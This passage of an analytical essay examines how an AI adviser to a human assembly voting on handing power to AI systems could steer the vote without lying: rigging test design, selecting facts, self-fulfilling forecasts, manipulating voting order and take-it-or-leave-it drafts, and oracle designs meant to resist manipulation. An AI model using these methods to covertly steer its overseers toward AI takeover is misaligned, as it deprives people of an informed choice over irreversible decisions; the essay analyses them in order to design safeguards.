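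The port's figure of 212 could involve the same kind of judgement. If a manager withdrew an instruction after the AI system objected, someone has to decide whether that counts as overruling. Including such cases might raise the total to 340. An adviser that wanted people to trust AI systems would have a reason to leave them out, and its statements about the remaining 212 would still be true.

Douglas concludes that scientists should weigh the consequences of error when they make these choices, because the public officials who use the results never see the choices. This would be a poor approach for an AI adviser, since it would let a system that may have a stake in the outcome apply its own values to the data. The assembly would do better to ask for both totals and the rule behind each.

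A fact can also mislead when it comes from a small study. Kociba's team gave each dose to 50 female rats, too few to detect a 1% increase in cancer. Some scientists took the lack of a visible effect at the lowest dose to mean that the dose was safe, while critics thought it might only reflect the limit of what the study could detect. Suppose AI systems ran 50 trial transfers and handed control back every time. If the true rate of refusal were 1%, there would still be about a 60% chance of seeing no refusals in 50 independent trials. An adviser could accurately report that there were no refusals, and members might take this as proof that refusals never happen.

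### Who designs the test

An adviser can influence a decision without misreporting anything if it can choose which facts people look for. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both initially think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge will convict if the probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to run, but must by law report the full result.

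The same numbers apply to an adviser that wants S. Suppose members think there is a 30% chance that a proposed set of successors is safe, and will approve S if that chance reaches 50%. The adviser designs a safety test, everyone knows how the test works, and the adviser reports the result honestly. The best design for the adviser passes every safe set of successors and three in seven of the unsafe ones. If 100 such assemblies each considered a different set, the average results would be as follows:

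| Successors | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Unsafe | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Half of the sets that pass are safe, so a pass raises the probability of safety to exactly 50%, and the assembly approves. It therefore approves S 60% of the time. It would approve S 30% of the time with a perfect test and never without a test. The members know that the adviser chose the test to get approval, but they still do best by following the result.

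The adviser might test systems on a port's ordinary working days, when many unsafe systems would behave well. Testing them during an emergency, or when they believed nobody could stop them, might catch more of the unsafe ones.

The assembly gains nothing from the adviser's test. Without it, the 100 assemblies would reject all 100 sets, including 30 safe ones. With it, they would approve 60 sets, including 30 unsafe ones. The number of mistakes is the same, but approving an unsafe set is irreversible.

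A threshold of 50% implies that members consider approving unsafe successors and rejecting safe ones equally bad, and few people would agree. If members thought that approving unsafe successors was nine times as bad, their threshold would be 90%. The approval rate cannot exceed the starting probability divided by the threshold, so the adviser's best design could then win approval only one time in three (0.3 / 0.9), barely more than the 30% that a perfect test would give. Caution about irreversible choices therefore removes most of the adviser's advantage, but only if members keep to the higher threshold when the results arrive.

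Stricter honesty rules would not change the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same even if the adviser may withhold some or all of its results, provided that the assembly knows which test the adviser ran and can verify whatever it discloses. They also mention that medical researchers must register a clinical trial before enrolling patients. Registration stops researchers from changing the design once they know the results, but they can still choose a favourable design at the start.

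The example depends on the adviser controlling all the evidence. If an unexpected witness came forward, the prosecutor could no longer be sure that the judge's belief would end up at exactly 50%. An assembly with its own inspectors in the ports would be harder to steer for the same reason. The adviser's advantage also disappears if members already favour S, but then an adviser who also favours S would have no reason to suggest a test.

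### Claims that nobody can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theoretical work on direct communication into models where the speaker can withhold information but not lie, and models where the speaker can say anything. Economists call the second kind "cheap talk", because a false message carries no more penalty for the speaker than a true one. An adviser that reports port logs fits the first kind of model, while one that testifies about its own experiences is close to cheap talk.

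The standard model of cheap talk comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both. The paper proves that when their interests differ, the sender reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in, even though it knows the exact value.

A simple version of the model shows why. Suppose the adviser knows how many of 100 shutdown orders the successors would obey after S. The members cannot check, and they consider every number from 0 to 100 equally likely. They also know that the adviser wants them to believe a number 10 higher than the true one. If they believed its exact figures, it would say 50 whenever the truth was 40, so they cannot take those figures at face value.

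The adviser can still credibly tell members whether the number is below or above 30. Members who hear "below 30" will guess 15, the middle of that range, and those who hear "above 30" will guess 65. When the true number is exactly 30, the adviser wants them to believe 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no preference between the two messages. It prefers a guess of 15 when the number is lower and 65 when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie about which side of 30 the number is on.

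Members can believe less of what the adviser says as the conflict of interest grows. If the adviser wanted to add only 2 to the true number, it could credibly tell members which of five ranges the number was in, but if it wanted to add 25 or more, nothing it said would carry any information. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* reports the same general pattern in the laboratory, where messages became less informative as the preferences of senders and receivers diverged.

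The receiver in this model knows how far the sender wants to push the estimate and in which direction. The assembly would be in a worse position, because its members might not know which way their adviser leaned and so could not tell whether to adjust its claims up or down.

Claims about whether the successors have experiences may be the most important ones that members cannot check. A system trained on human writing can fluently describe pain or deny feeling it, whether or not it feels any. A facts-only role protects members least on this question, even though the answer could decide many of their votes.

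### Persuading people with information

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that AI systems were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. Supporters of a facts-only role, however, tend to assume that information influences people less than advocacy does.

Researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers had told the models to argue for a particular side on one of 707 issues, using one of eight strategies chosen at random. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

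The most effective strategy was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points achieved when the instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible. Political campaigners use moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences, but both did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average.

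Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the experiment's conditions. These associations do not prove that adding a claim to a conversation would have made it that much more persuasive.

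An automated checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Instructions to use information lowered accuracy in the most persuasive models. For a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o released in March 2025, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly than the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, false claims were not associated with greater persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. If errors are a by-product, correcting every one could leave most of an adviser's influence intact.

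These models were trying to persuade people, which a facts-only adviser would not be allowed to do. The finding still matters because an adviser with a hidden preference might behave like them, and a ban on advocacy would leave it free to use the most effective of the eight strategies. The study measured opinions within a few minutes of a conversation, but when the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The newest models tested dated from spring 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues doubted whether people would sit through long, detailed political discussions outside a paid study, though members of an assembly on succession would have more reason to.

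Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found much less influence in a later experiment, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. They entered people in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, others with another participant, and the rest with nobody. After exclusions, the study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

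The AI advisers wrote about eight times as many words as the human ones and more often gave facts about the charity. Participants rated them as more trustworthy (5.6 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale) and more convincing. But on average, people planned to give £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 if they had talked to nobody. These differences in planned giving were small enough to be due to chance. People also did not change their plans significantly more when their adviser had given facts about the charity.

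The AI advisers in this study gave opinions as well as facts, so it was not a pure test of a facts-only role. They recommended a particular split more often than the human advisers did, and they usually endorsed what the participant already meant to do. When advisers suggested an amount, the average was £36.70 for the AI and £35.90 for the humans. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it apparently adapted to the user instead of arguing for that split. The study is also too small to rule out effects of a few pounds.

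The two experiments are compatible. Models instructed to persuade changed people's minds on political questions, while a model without that instruction did not change what people did with their own money. So supplying many facts may have little effect by itself, and the danger depends on whether the adviser is selecting them for a purpose. Members might not notice such selection. In both groups that received advice in the donation study, participants who thought the adviser agreed with them were less likely to think it was manipulating them.

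### Rules for a facts-only adviser

The most valuable rule would be that the assembly sets the questions and designs the tests itself. In the safety example, if human designers found a harder test that passed only one unsafe set of successors in seven, 40 of the 100 assemblies would approve S instead of 60, and 10 would be wrong to do so instead of 30. But members would hear only about what they thought to ask. Magistrates' legal advisers volunteer points of law because magistrates may not know that a question exists, and an AI adviser's best contribution could be to point out a danger nobody else had noticed. The assembly could let the adviser propose questions in writing to a human office, which would publish all of them, including those it rejected. That would restore some of the adviser's power to select what members hear about, but others could see how it used that power.

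Members could also demand probabilities instead of flat statements and write down their thresholds before they hear any figures. A member who decided in January that S required 99% would find it harder to accept 70% in June. Each member could set a personal threshold, so the assembly would not need to agree on how bad each mistake was. But if the thresholds were published, the adviser would know exactly what level of confidence it had to produce, so this rule is safe only if somebody else designs the tests. A probability could also make a guess about machine experience look like a measurement. The adviser should give a range and say which theories produce the top and bottom of it.

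For counts and classifications, the adviser could report the total under each reasonable definition, and human teams could reclassify a sample without knowing where the cases came from. Larger trials would make rare failures easier to detect. Both take money and time. Douglas cites an estimate of about $3 million for a single two-year cancer study of 200 rats, and a trial in which AI systems ran ports would cost far more.

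The assembly could limit persuasion by quantity by requiring the AI to give short written answers, sent to every member, with a cap on the number of claims and a source for each. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A cap would also make checking possible. The most persuasive set-ups in those experiments produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, so if 300 members each had one conversation, human checkers would have about 6,600 claims to verify. Members would lose the chance to ask the AI follow-up questions, which some would need to understand the answers. They could ask human experts instead, but those experts would know less than the AI.

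Claims that nobody can check need a separate rule. The assembly could refuse to hear AI advisers on whether AI systems have experiences and rely on human researchers instead, or it could hear them as witnesses and label their statements as testimony. Refusing would keep out the least reliable evidence, but if the successors do have experiences, it would also exclude the only beings who could know this at first hand.

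## Modelling the consequences of succession

The claim that people have a 60% chance of still being able to run the power grid unaided after ten years of L is a forecast. Nobody can check it on the day of the vote, whereas anyone with access to the port's logs can check how often its AI systems overruled the managers last year. The forecast depends on a model, which is a set of assumptions about how the world works. These might cover how quickly engineers lose skills they no longer use, how many of them retire, and whether anyone pays for practice drills.

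A forecast also needs a time horizon. The chance might be 95% after two years and 10% after thirty, so an adviser that picked the horizon could make L look safe or dangerous without misreporting anything. Somebody also has to decide what to count. "Unaided" could mean restoring power within a day of the AI systems stopping or within a month, and a member worried about hospitals would want the shorter limit. Comparing D, L and S then requires a measure of how good or bad each consequence is. An adviser that supplies this measure is making a value judgement, in addition to taking the inductive risk that comes with any uncertain claim.

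### Two futures

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two futures, as in this invented example. In future A, the assembly keeps choosing D, and 10 billion people each have a welfare of 80 a year. In future B, the assembly has chosen S, no humans remain, and 1 trillion digital minds each have a welfare of 3 a year. A life with a welfare of zero is neither good nor bad for whoever lives it, so the minds in B have lives only just worth living.

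Averagism, unlike totalism, divides total welfare by the number of individuals. A critical level of 5 means subtracting 5 from each individual's welfare before summing, so each life in B counts as −2.

| Measure | Future A | Future B | Better future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 800 billion | 3,000 billion | B |
| Average welfare | 80 | 3 | A |
| Total above a critical level of 5 | 750 billion | −2,000 billion | A |

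Three members could accept the same forecast and still disagree about which future to prefer. An adviser that reported only that B contains nearly four times as much welfare would be correct, but it would also be choosing totalism for members who had never heard of it. The two futures tie at a critical level of about 2.2, which is low, and A ranks higher at any level above that.

The number of years a model covers can also change the ranking. The totals above are for a single year. If B started with 100 billion digital minds and reached 1 trillion only after 20 years, A would have the higher cumulative total through year 24, and B would overtake it in year 25. Two models with the same estimates for every year would therefore rank the futures differently if one covered 20 years and the other 30.

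All of this assumes that the digital minds have welfare, which the assembly would not know. Let p be the probability that they do. The expected total welfare of B is then p × 3,000 billion, and it exceeds A's 800 billion only if

p > 800 / 3,000, or about 27%.

If an adviser put p at 20%, B's expected total would be 600 billion and A would win. At 35%, B's total would be 1,050 billion and B would win. Either estimate could be reasonable, given how much theories of experience disagree. So whoever supplies the probability can settle the ranking for every member who cares about total welfare, without recommending anything.

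This does not affect members who use average welfare or a critical level of 5, since for them B loses even if p is 100%. Their ranking depends instead on the digital minds' welfare. If that were 6 instead of 3, B would win on a critical level of 5 by 1,000 billion to 750 billion. An adviser that favoured S and knew which theories members held would know whether to adjust p or the welfare estimate.

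The assembly could reduce this power by asking for the tipping points first. Anyone can calculate the 27% tipping point without estimating p, and members can then ask several groups of researchers whether p is above or below it. A member might also want p to exceed 27% by some margin before choosing Future B. At a p of 30%, Future B has the higher expected total, but it is irreversible and has a 70% chance of containing nobody whose life matters to that member. Expected totals don't account for worry about that risk.

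### When every model gives the same number

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives reason to doubt that asking many AI systems for the probability avoids depending on one of them. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings, which control how long it works on a question before replying. Kauk took the question word for word from a 2023 survey, in which 1,321 AI researchers had answered it.

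| | 241 models | 1,321 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

Kauk averaged each model's five answers, which makes the models look slightly more alike than they are. Based on his figures for how much answers varied from run to run, single answers would have a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, still only a quarter of that of the researchers' answers.

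Other groups of people differ even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard University a slightly reworded version of the question, and the median answer beforehand fell between 40% and 60%. Because of the rewording and the unrepresentative audience, the result is no guide to the true risk. It does show that answers depend heavily on which people are asked, whereas they vary much less between language models.

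The models probably agree because they learned from the same material. In 18% of their answers, the explanation mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the 10% is plausibly an average of what people have written, shaped by the developers' training. He warns that AI systems may convey "a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans". Newer models also agree more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points among those released from 5 March 2026 on, compared with 5.5 among those released earlier.

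If the assembly's 300 members each consulted a different model, almost all would get a figure below 16%. A member willing to accept a risk of up to 20% would get similar reassurance from nearly every model, and might mistake twenty matching answers for twenty independent judgements.

More expensive models gave higher estimates, with a typical model's figure rising from 7.0% at the cheap end of the market to 13.2% at the expensive end. Kauk uses price as a rough stand-in for capability, so more capable models may understand the danger better, but he says his data cannot show this. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates, though the maximum setting raised the top of the models' 90% ranges by 2.7 points.

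These results show no slant in favour of AI. The models' median is above the researchers' median and below their mean, and 88% of answers gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause of the catastrophe.

Kauk's question would serve the assembly badly because it does not specify which option humanity takes. It also treats permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe, but S by definition transfers power to AI systems permanently, and a member who welcomed S would not call that a catastrophe. The assembly would need separate forecasts for D, L and S, with each bad outcome described explicitly. It could get them from many models cheaply, since Kauk's 3,330 queries cost about $35 in total. It could also vary the wording and language of the prompt, whereas Kauk used a single English prompt. Members should then see the models' answers alongside the full range of human answers.

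### Forecasts that change what they predict

A widely believed forecast can affect the event it describes, an effect machine-learning researchers call performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who held that any authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that made it wrong. Some forecasts make themselves less accurate, such as a traffic forecast that sends drivers onto other roads. Others help make themselves true. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of the American property company Zillow, whose estimates of house prices affect what houses sell for. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) claims that the effect occurs whenever a model's prediction concerns people.

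A forecast that succession is inevitable can make itself true. Suppose a body of 300 members is voting on succession. Sixty will vote for it whatever happens, and another 60 will vote against it. The remaining 180 would rather keep humans in charge, but if they thought succession was coming anyway, they would vote for it now in the hope of better terms. If an AI adviser forecasts that succession will pass, 240 members vote for it. If the adviser forecasts that it will fail, only 60 do. Either forecast would prove accurate, so the adviser's accuracy record cannot show that it chose the outcome.

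The forecast could also backfire. If the 180 members resented the word "inevitable" and voted against whichever result the adviser announced, any flat prediction would be wrong. But Morgenstern was too pessimistic. In 1954 the economist Franco Modigliani and others showed that a correct forecast still exists as long as people respond to it gradually. Suppose the adviser publishes the share of votes it expects S to win, and the number of members who vote for S falls steadily from 240 to 60 as the forecast share rises from 0 to 100%. A forecast of 50% then leads 150 members, half the total, to vote for S, so it is correct.

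A correct forecast of this sort may still be a bad one to publish. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a forecaster can always efficiently find predictions that are well calibrated even when they influence outcomes (events given a 30% chance, for instance, happen about 30% of the time), but adds that such predictions are "not always desirable". In the divided assembly, the forecast that S will pass meets every test of accuracy, but publishing it leads the assembly to hand the world to AI systems against the wishes of most members.

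*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an AI system about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. If an AI adviser warned that engineers would forget how to run the power grid, and an assembly paid for drills, the engineers would keep their skills and the warning would look like a mistake. Training the adviser only to be accurate would therefore discourage it from giving the warnings that do the most good.

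The assembly should ask its AI adviser what would follow from each option, and never which option the assembly will choose. This removes much of the danger that a forecast will bring about what it predicts. Conditional forecasts also make warnings fairer to judge. A warning that skills will be gone in ten years without drills is not wrong if the drills take place and the skills survive. The rule gives less protection against forecasts about the outside world. An adviser could tell members that other countries will hand power to AI systems within five years, and if every country's adviser said so, each country might hurry to be first.

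### Predictors without goals

The 180 undecided members are most at risk from a forecaster that favours one side. To address this kind of risk, some researchers have looked for ways to build an AI system that only answers questions, called an oracle, and to make sure that it gains nothing from steering the people who ask.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that confining the system is not enough, because even a perfectly confined oracle can affect the world through its answers. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that some answer would trick its keepers into releasing it, and that it would get its greatest reward from escaping. They then propose two designs that should be safe even under these worst-case assumptions.

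In the counterfactual design, the oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Someone asks a question with a measurable answer, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle gives its answer. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure.
3. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the real result and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.
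4. Without an erasure, the oracle shuts down with no reward, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle cannot gain reward by manipulating readers, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its prediction. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion using a causal diagram, in which events in the world where people read the prediction do not affect the reward.

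Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was erased before investors saw it, the company's profit was a fixed number. If investors saw the forecast, the profit was 70% of that number plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course to make 6 would therefore make 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's errors fell to zero on the hidden forecasts but not on the public ones, because it had learned to predict profits when investors saw no forecast. A forecaster rewarded for the accuracy of its public forecasts would have announced 10.5, the only forecast that would match the resulting profit (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). Publishing that forecast would have raised the company's profit by 75%.

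The counterfactual design suits limited transfers much better than full succession. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody actually tries the treatment after an erasure. The assembly could do this with ports by hiding the forecast for one port in twenty, going ahead with the transfer there, and comparing the forecast with the result. To do the same for S, it would have to adopt S without reading the forecast, and then rely on a scoring system that the successors could tamper with. The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* hides no real answers, because the erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning. No forecasts are lost, but the design provides no experience of a succession to learn from.

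Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of permitted answers, perhaps only yes or no, since such a short message is unlikely to persuade anyone to release the oracle. People do read these answers, so the design is unsuitable for questions where predicting an outcome makes it likely. In the divided assembly, answering "yes" to "Will S pass?" would make S pass. Using several oracles together also requires care, because answers that are harmless separately could be dangerous when combined.

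*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes a more ambitious proposal, called Scientist AI, which aims to leave out the goals altogether. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its training would reward explaining a fixed body of data and would never depend on events in the real world. It would keep no memory between questions, so it could not pursue a plan across conversations.

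A Scientist AI might correct the borrowed consensus that Kauk found. Language models learn to reproduce what people write, whereas a Scientist AI would treat a published estimate as evidence that someone wrote it, then infer why. Possible explanations would include the writer's ignorance of the truth, employer and mood. If it worked, the case for recusing it would also be weaker than for any other adviser, because it would have no stake of its own, although its developer might.

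Bengio and colleagues acknowledge several ways their proposed system could go wrong. A system that tried to maximise its long-term accuracy might benefit from making the world more predictable. Even a system optimised only to answer the present question accurately could face several self-fulfilling answers and, in effect, choose between them. Goals might also emerge unintentionally. They consider this unlikely because a theory with a hidden agenda would take longer to write down, and the system would halve a theory's starting probability for every extra bit of length, so ten extra bits would make it about a thousand times lower. They accept that the danger needs more research, and that asking the system for plans of action could bring goals back.

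Bengio and colleagues guard against self-fulfilling forecasts mainly by asking what would happen if the system's answer had no influence on the world. That premise is awkward for questions about succession. The successors might be descendants of the system itself, so it would have to imagine a world that AI systems govern and on which its own answers have no effect. They warn that any probability is consistent with an impossible premise, so a hidden agenda could determine which one the system gives. They suggest rejecting questions with extremely improbable premises. A cautious version of the system might therefore refuse the questions about succession that members most wanted to ask.

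A second copy would also judge whether revealing an answer could do harm, such as swaying an election, and the answer would be withheld if so. But assembly members consult an adviser so that its forecasts can influence their votes. Someone would have to tell the second copy which kinds of influence are improper, and the assembly faces the same question when it writes rules for its advisers.

Designing the system well would not settle whether the digital minds in future B have welfare. Suppose there are only two theories, one on which they have welfare and one on which they do not, and both fit every observation equally well. The system's answer would then depend entirely on the lengths of the theories. If the theory on which they have welfare took one more bit to write down than the other, its probability would be a third, and B would have the higher expected total. If it took two more bits,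 its probability would be a fifth, and A would have the higher expected total. A theory's length depends partly on the language chosen to write it, so the answer of a predictor with no goals could still reflect a choice its designers did not notice making.

Scientist AI is so far a research plan, so the assembly may have to use ordinary language models. It could test them using a suggestion from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which is to tell a model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, and then ask it what they will do next. If the model's predictions shifted towards actions that gave AI systems more authority, the assembly would have a reason not to use that model.

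### How the climate panel presents options

Even a perfect predictor would need rules for presenting its predictions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has long tried to inform policy without prescribing it. Its experience is relevant to the assembly because climate policy also involves long time horizons, disputed values and models that few politicians can check.

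In *Cartography of policy paths* (2015), the economist Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch reject two common ways of dividing work between experts and politicians. In the technocratic model, experts choose both the goals and the means. In the decisionist model, politicians choose the goals and experts find the means, which sounds like a restricted advisory role. Edenhofer and Kowarsch object that experts cannot describe the means without value judgements, since words such as "risk" and "efficiency" already contain some.

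They also object that people cannot sensibly fix their goals before they know what achieving them involves. Their example is a government that decides to keep global warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible. The cheapest plan might rely on growing large amounts of fuel crops, which could raise food prices and cause further emissions through changes in land use. The government might then add food security to its goals or even reconsider the 2°C limit. So they want researchers to act as mapmakers, setting out several alternative pathways, each with its side effects, uncertainties and disputed value assumptions, and to leave the choice to politicians and the public.

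Letting members revise their goals after hearing the forecasts would suit the assembly. Members who voted in January to pursue the greatest total welfare might discover in June that their goal led to future B, with no humans in it, and conclude that total welfare was not what they had wanted. But members who can revise their goals can also be steered, which is the reason for writing down thresholds in advance. The assembly could allow revisions but require each member to record the change and the reason for it, so that it would be easier to tell whether a member had learned something or had given way to a persuasive forecast.

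Edenhofer and Kowarsch found that the panel already followed their approach to some extent. Its 2014 report on cutting emissions compared the consequences of several levels of ambition without recommending one, and included a chapter on ethics. The equivalent 2022 report stated that its pathways "are neither predictions nor forecasts", and that most made no explicit assumptions about global equity.

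Critics reply that governments leave out such warnings when they cite the results. Kanitkar and Jayaraman (2025), in *Climate Justice and Equitable Futures*, trace how one result from the 2022 report was used. In the modelled pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C, greenhouse gas emissions fall by 43% by 2030. At the 2022 climate summit, governments cited this projection as what the target "requires", without the caveats about the models' assumptions, and later summits did much the same.

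Kanitkar and Jayaraman show that those assumptions had large consequences. Most of the models look for the cheapest way to cut emissions anywhere in the world. If storing carbon in Asian forests costs less than burning less gas in North America, the model uses the forests. Many also keep present income inequality roughly fixed. In the 1.5°C pathways, average income per head in 2050 therefore ranges from about $9,000 in the poorest region to $72,000 in the richest. Sub-Saharan Africa makes the steepest cuts in the 2020s. The pathways are not recommendations, but a government that makes one a requirement also adopts the inequality in it.

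Kanitkar and Jayaraman write as advocates for developing countries, and the panel did publish the caveats that others left out. But concern about fairness in the models is widespread. Low, Brutschin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 39 experts about how to address it for *Expert perspectives on incorporating justice considerations into integrated assessment modelling*. Scenario Compass' *Contribution to IPCC AR7*, a call for scenarios for the panel's next report, lists equity and justice as highlighted topics.

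Publishing a pathway can also make it more likely to happen. Many pathways in the IPCC's 2014 report depended on burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, a technology that was still largely unproven. It has since appeared more and more in national policy scenarios, and some critics think the pathways made it look indispensable. Pathways that showed humans living comfortably under AI rule could likewise make succession seem normal before anyone had argued for it.

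The assembly could require every welfare figure to be stated with its value assumption. Its rules would prohibit "B has 2,200 billion more welfare than A" but allow "B leads by 2,200 billion on total welfare, and A leads by 2,750 billion on a critical level of 5". Journalists would still shorten the statement, but members would always see both comparisons.

The panel once commissioned scenarios itself, including forty for a report in 2000. *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* (Nappo, 2026) describes an objection raised at a 2005 workshop that the panel had "a potential conflict of interest" if it both created and assessed scenarios, particularly as many of the modellers also worked on its reports. The panel now assesses only the scenarios that research teams choose to send. An AI system that built a model of succession and then judged how plausible it was would have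 the same conflict, so the assembly should give the two jobs to different parties.

Relying on volunteers also produces an uneven set of scenarios. Teams submitted more than 2,000 global scenarios for the 2022 report, and nearly 1,700 passed some basic checks. But they came from only about two dozen models, and far more of them came from some families of models than from others. Nappo concludes that the proportions in such a collection can't be treated as probabilities. If AI developers sent the assembly 1,000 simulations of S, and humans fared well in 900 of them, that wouldn't mean humans had a 90% chance of faring well, because one developer might have sent more simulations just because it had more computers to spare.

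Nappo also argues that the panel's neutrality about what teams should model makes its reports less useful, for example because they include too little about the effects on particular countries. He leans towards reform but warns that taking more control over the scenarios would be politically risky for the panel. The assembly is in a better position, because it exists to make a political choice and need not appear neutral about which questions matter. It could have a human office commission the missing scenarios, including ones in which L goes badly and people have to take back control quickly. If it left that to the adviser, even an honest adviser could favour an outcome through its choice of which versions of D, L and S to model.

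## Drafting the options

An AI adviser could write the versions of D, L and S on which the assembly votes, and do so quickly and well. The job looks modest because members can amend a draft, reject it or write their own.

Small choices of wording can still determine the outcome. Suppose two drafts of L both hand the ports to AI systems for ten years. Under the first draft, the transfer then ends unless a majority votes to renew it, and under the second it continues unless a majority votes to end it. If the 300 members split evenly, the first draft returns the ports to people and the second leaves the AI systems in charge.

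The drafter gains more power if it also chooses which drafts go to a vote and in what order. Political scientists call this agenda control, and several of their results show how powerful it can be.

### The order of the votes

Imagine that the assembly consists of three blocs of 100 members, who rank the options as follows.

| Bloc | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | D | L | S |
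| Gradualist | L | S | D |
| All-or-nothing | S | D | L |

Cautious members distrust any transfer of power to AI systems. Gradualists want a trial first but think delay is the most dangerous course, perhaps because of an arms race. All-or-nothing members want AI systems to take over, and expect shared rule to be worse than rule by either humans or AI alone.

D then beats L, L beats S, and S beats D, each by 200 votes to 100. If the assembly votes on two options and puts the winner against the third, the result depends entirely on the order of the votes.

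| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| D against L | D | D against S | S |
| L against S | L | L against D | D |
| S against D | S | S against L | L |

Whichever option comes last wins. A drafter that controlled the timetable could therefore get S without saying a word in its favour.

This assumes that members vote for whichever of the two options they prefer. But if they look ahead, cautious members can see, when D meets L and S is still to come, that D would lose to S, which they like least, while L would beat S. They would therefore vote for L, and L would win. However, the drafter can put D last instead. Gradualists can then see that L would lose to D, so they vote for S over L in the first round, and S beats D in the second. The drafter only has to know whether members look ahead, and a system that has talked to all 300 of them may know this better than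 anyone.

If the all-or-nothing members rank L second, L beats both other options whatever the voting order. A drafter that wanted the order to matter could therefore write a version of L that supporters of S would hate, for example one that let people switch off the AI systems running the ports without notice.

In an ordinary parliament, a majority that loses from such a sequence can reopen the question the next year. The assembly could also reopen it after D or L, but not after S, so a drafter that wanted S would need the right order only once.

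### A take-it-or-leave-it proposal

A drafter can also gain when members' preferences are perfectly orderly, if members cannot amend its proposal. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this case in 1978. In a simple example, the authority that AI systems receive is measured on a scale from 0 (the status quo) to 10 (nearly everything). The median member, who has as many colleagues wanting more as wanting less, wants 4, and the drafter wants 10. Each member votes for whichever outcome is closer to their ideal.

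The status quo is 4 points from what the median member wants. A proposal x is closer, and so gets her vote, if

|x − 4| < 4, which for a proposal above 4 means x < 8.

The drafter therefore proposes 7.9. The median member and everyone who wants more than she does vote for it, so it passes. The assembly has transferred almost twice as much authority as its median member wanted, even though everyone voted freely and those who voted yes preferred the proposal to transferring nothing.

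The drafter's power depends on how bad the status quo looks to the median member. A median member who wanted only 1 would accept nothing above 2. But if forecasts persuaded the member who wants 4 that delay was as bad as an outcome 6 points away from her ideal, she would accept anything below 10. An adviser that both forecast the consequences of D and drafted L could widen the range of drafts she would accept, so the assembly should give those jobs to different parties.

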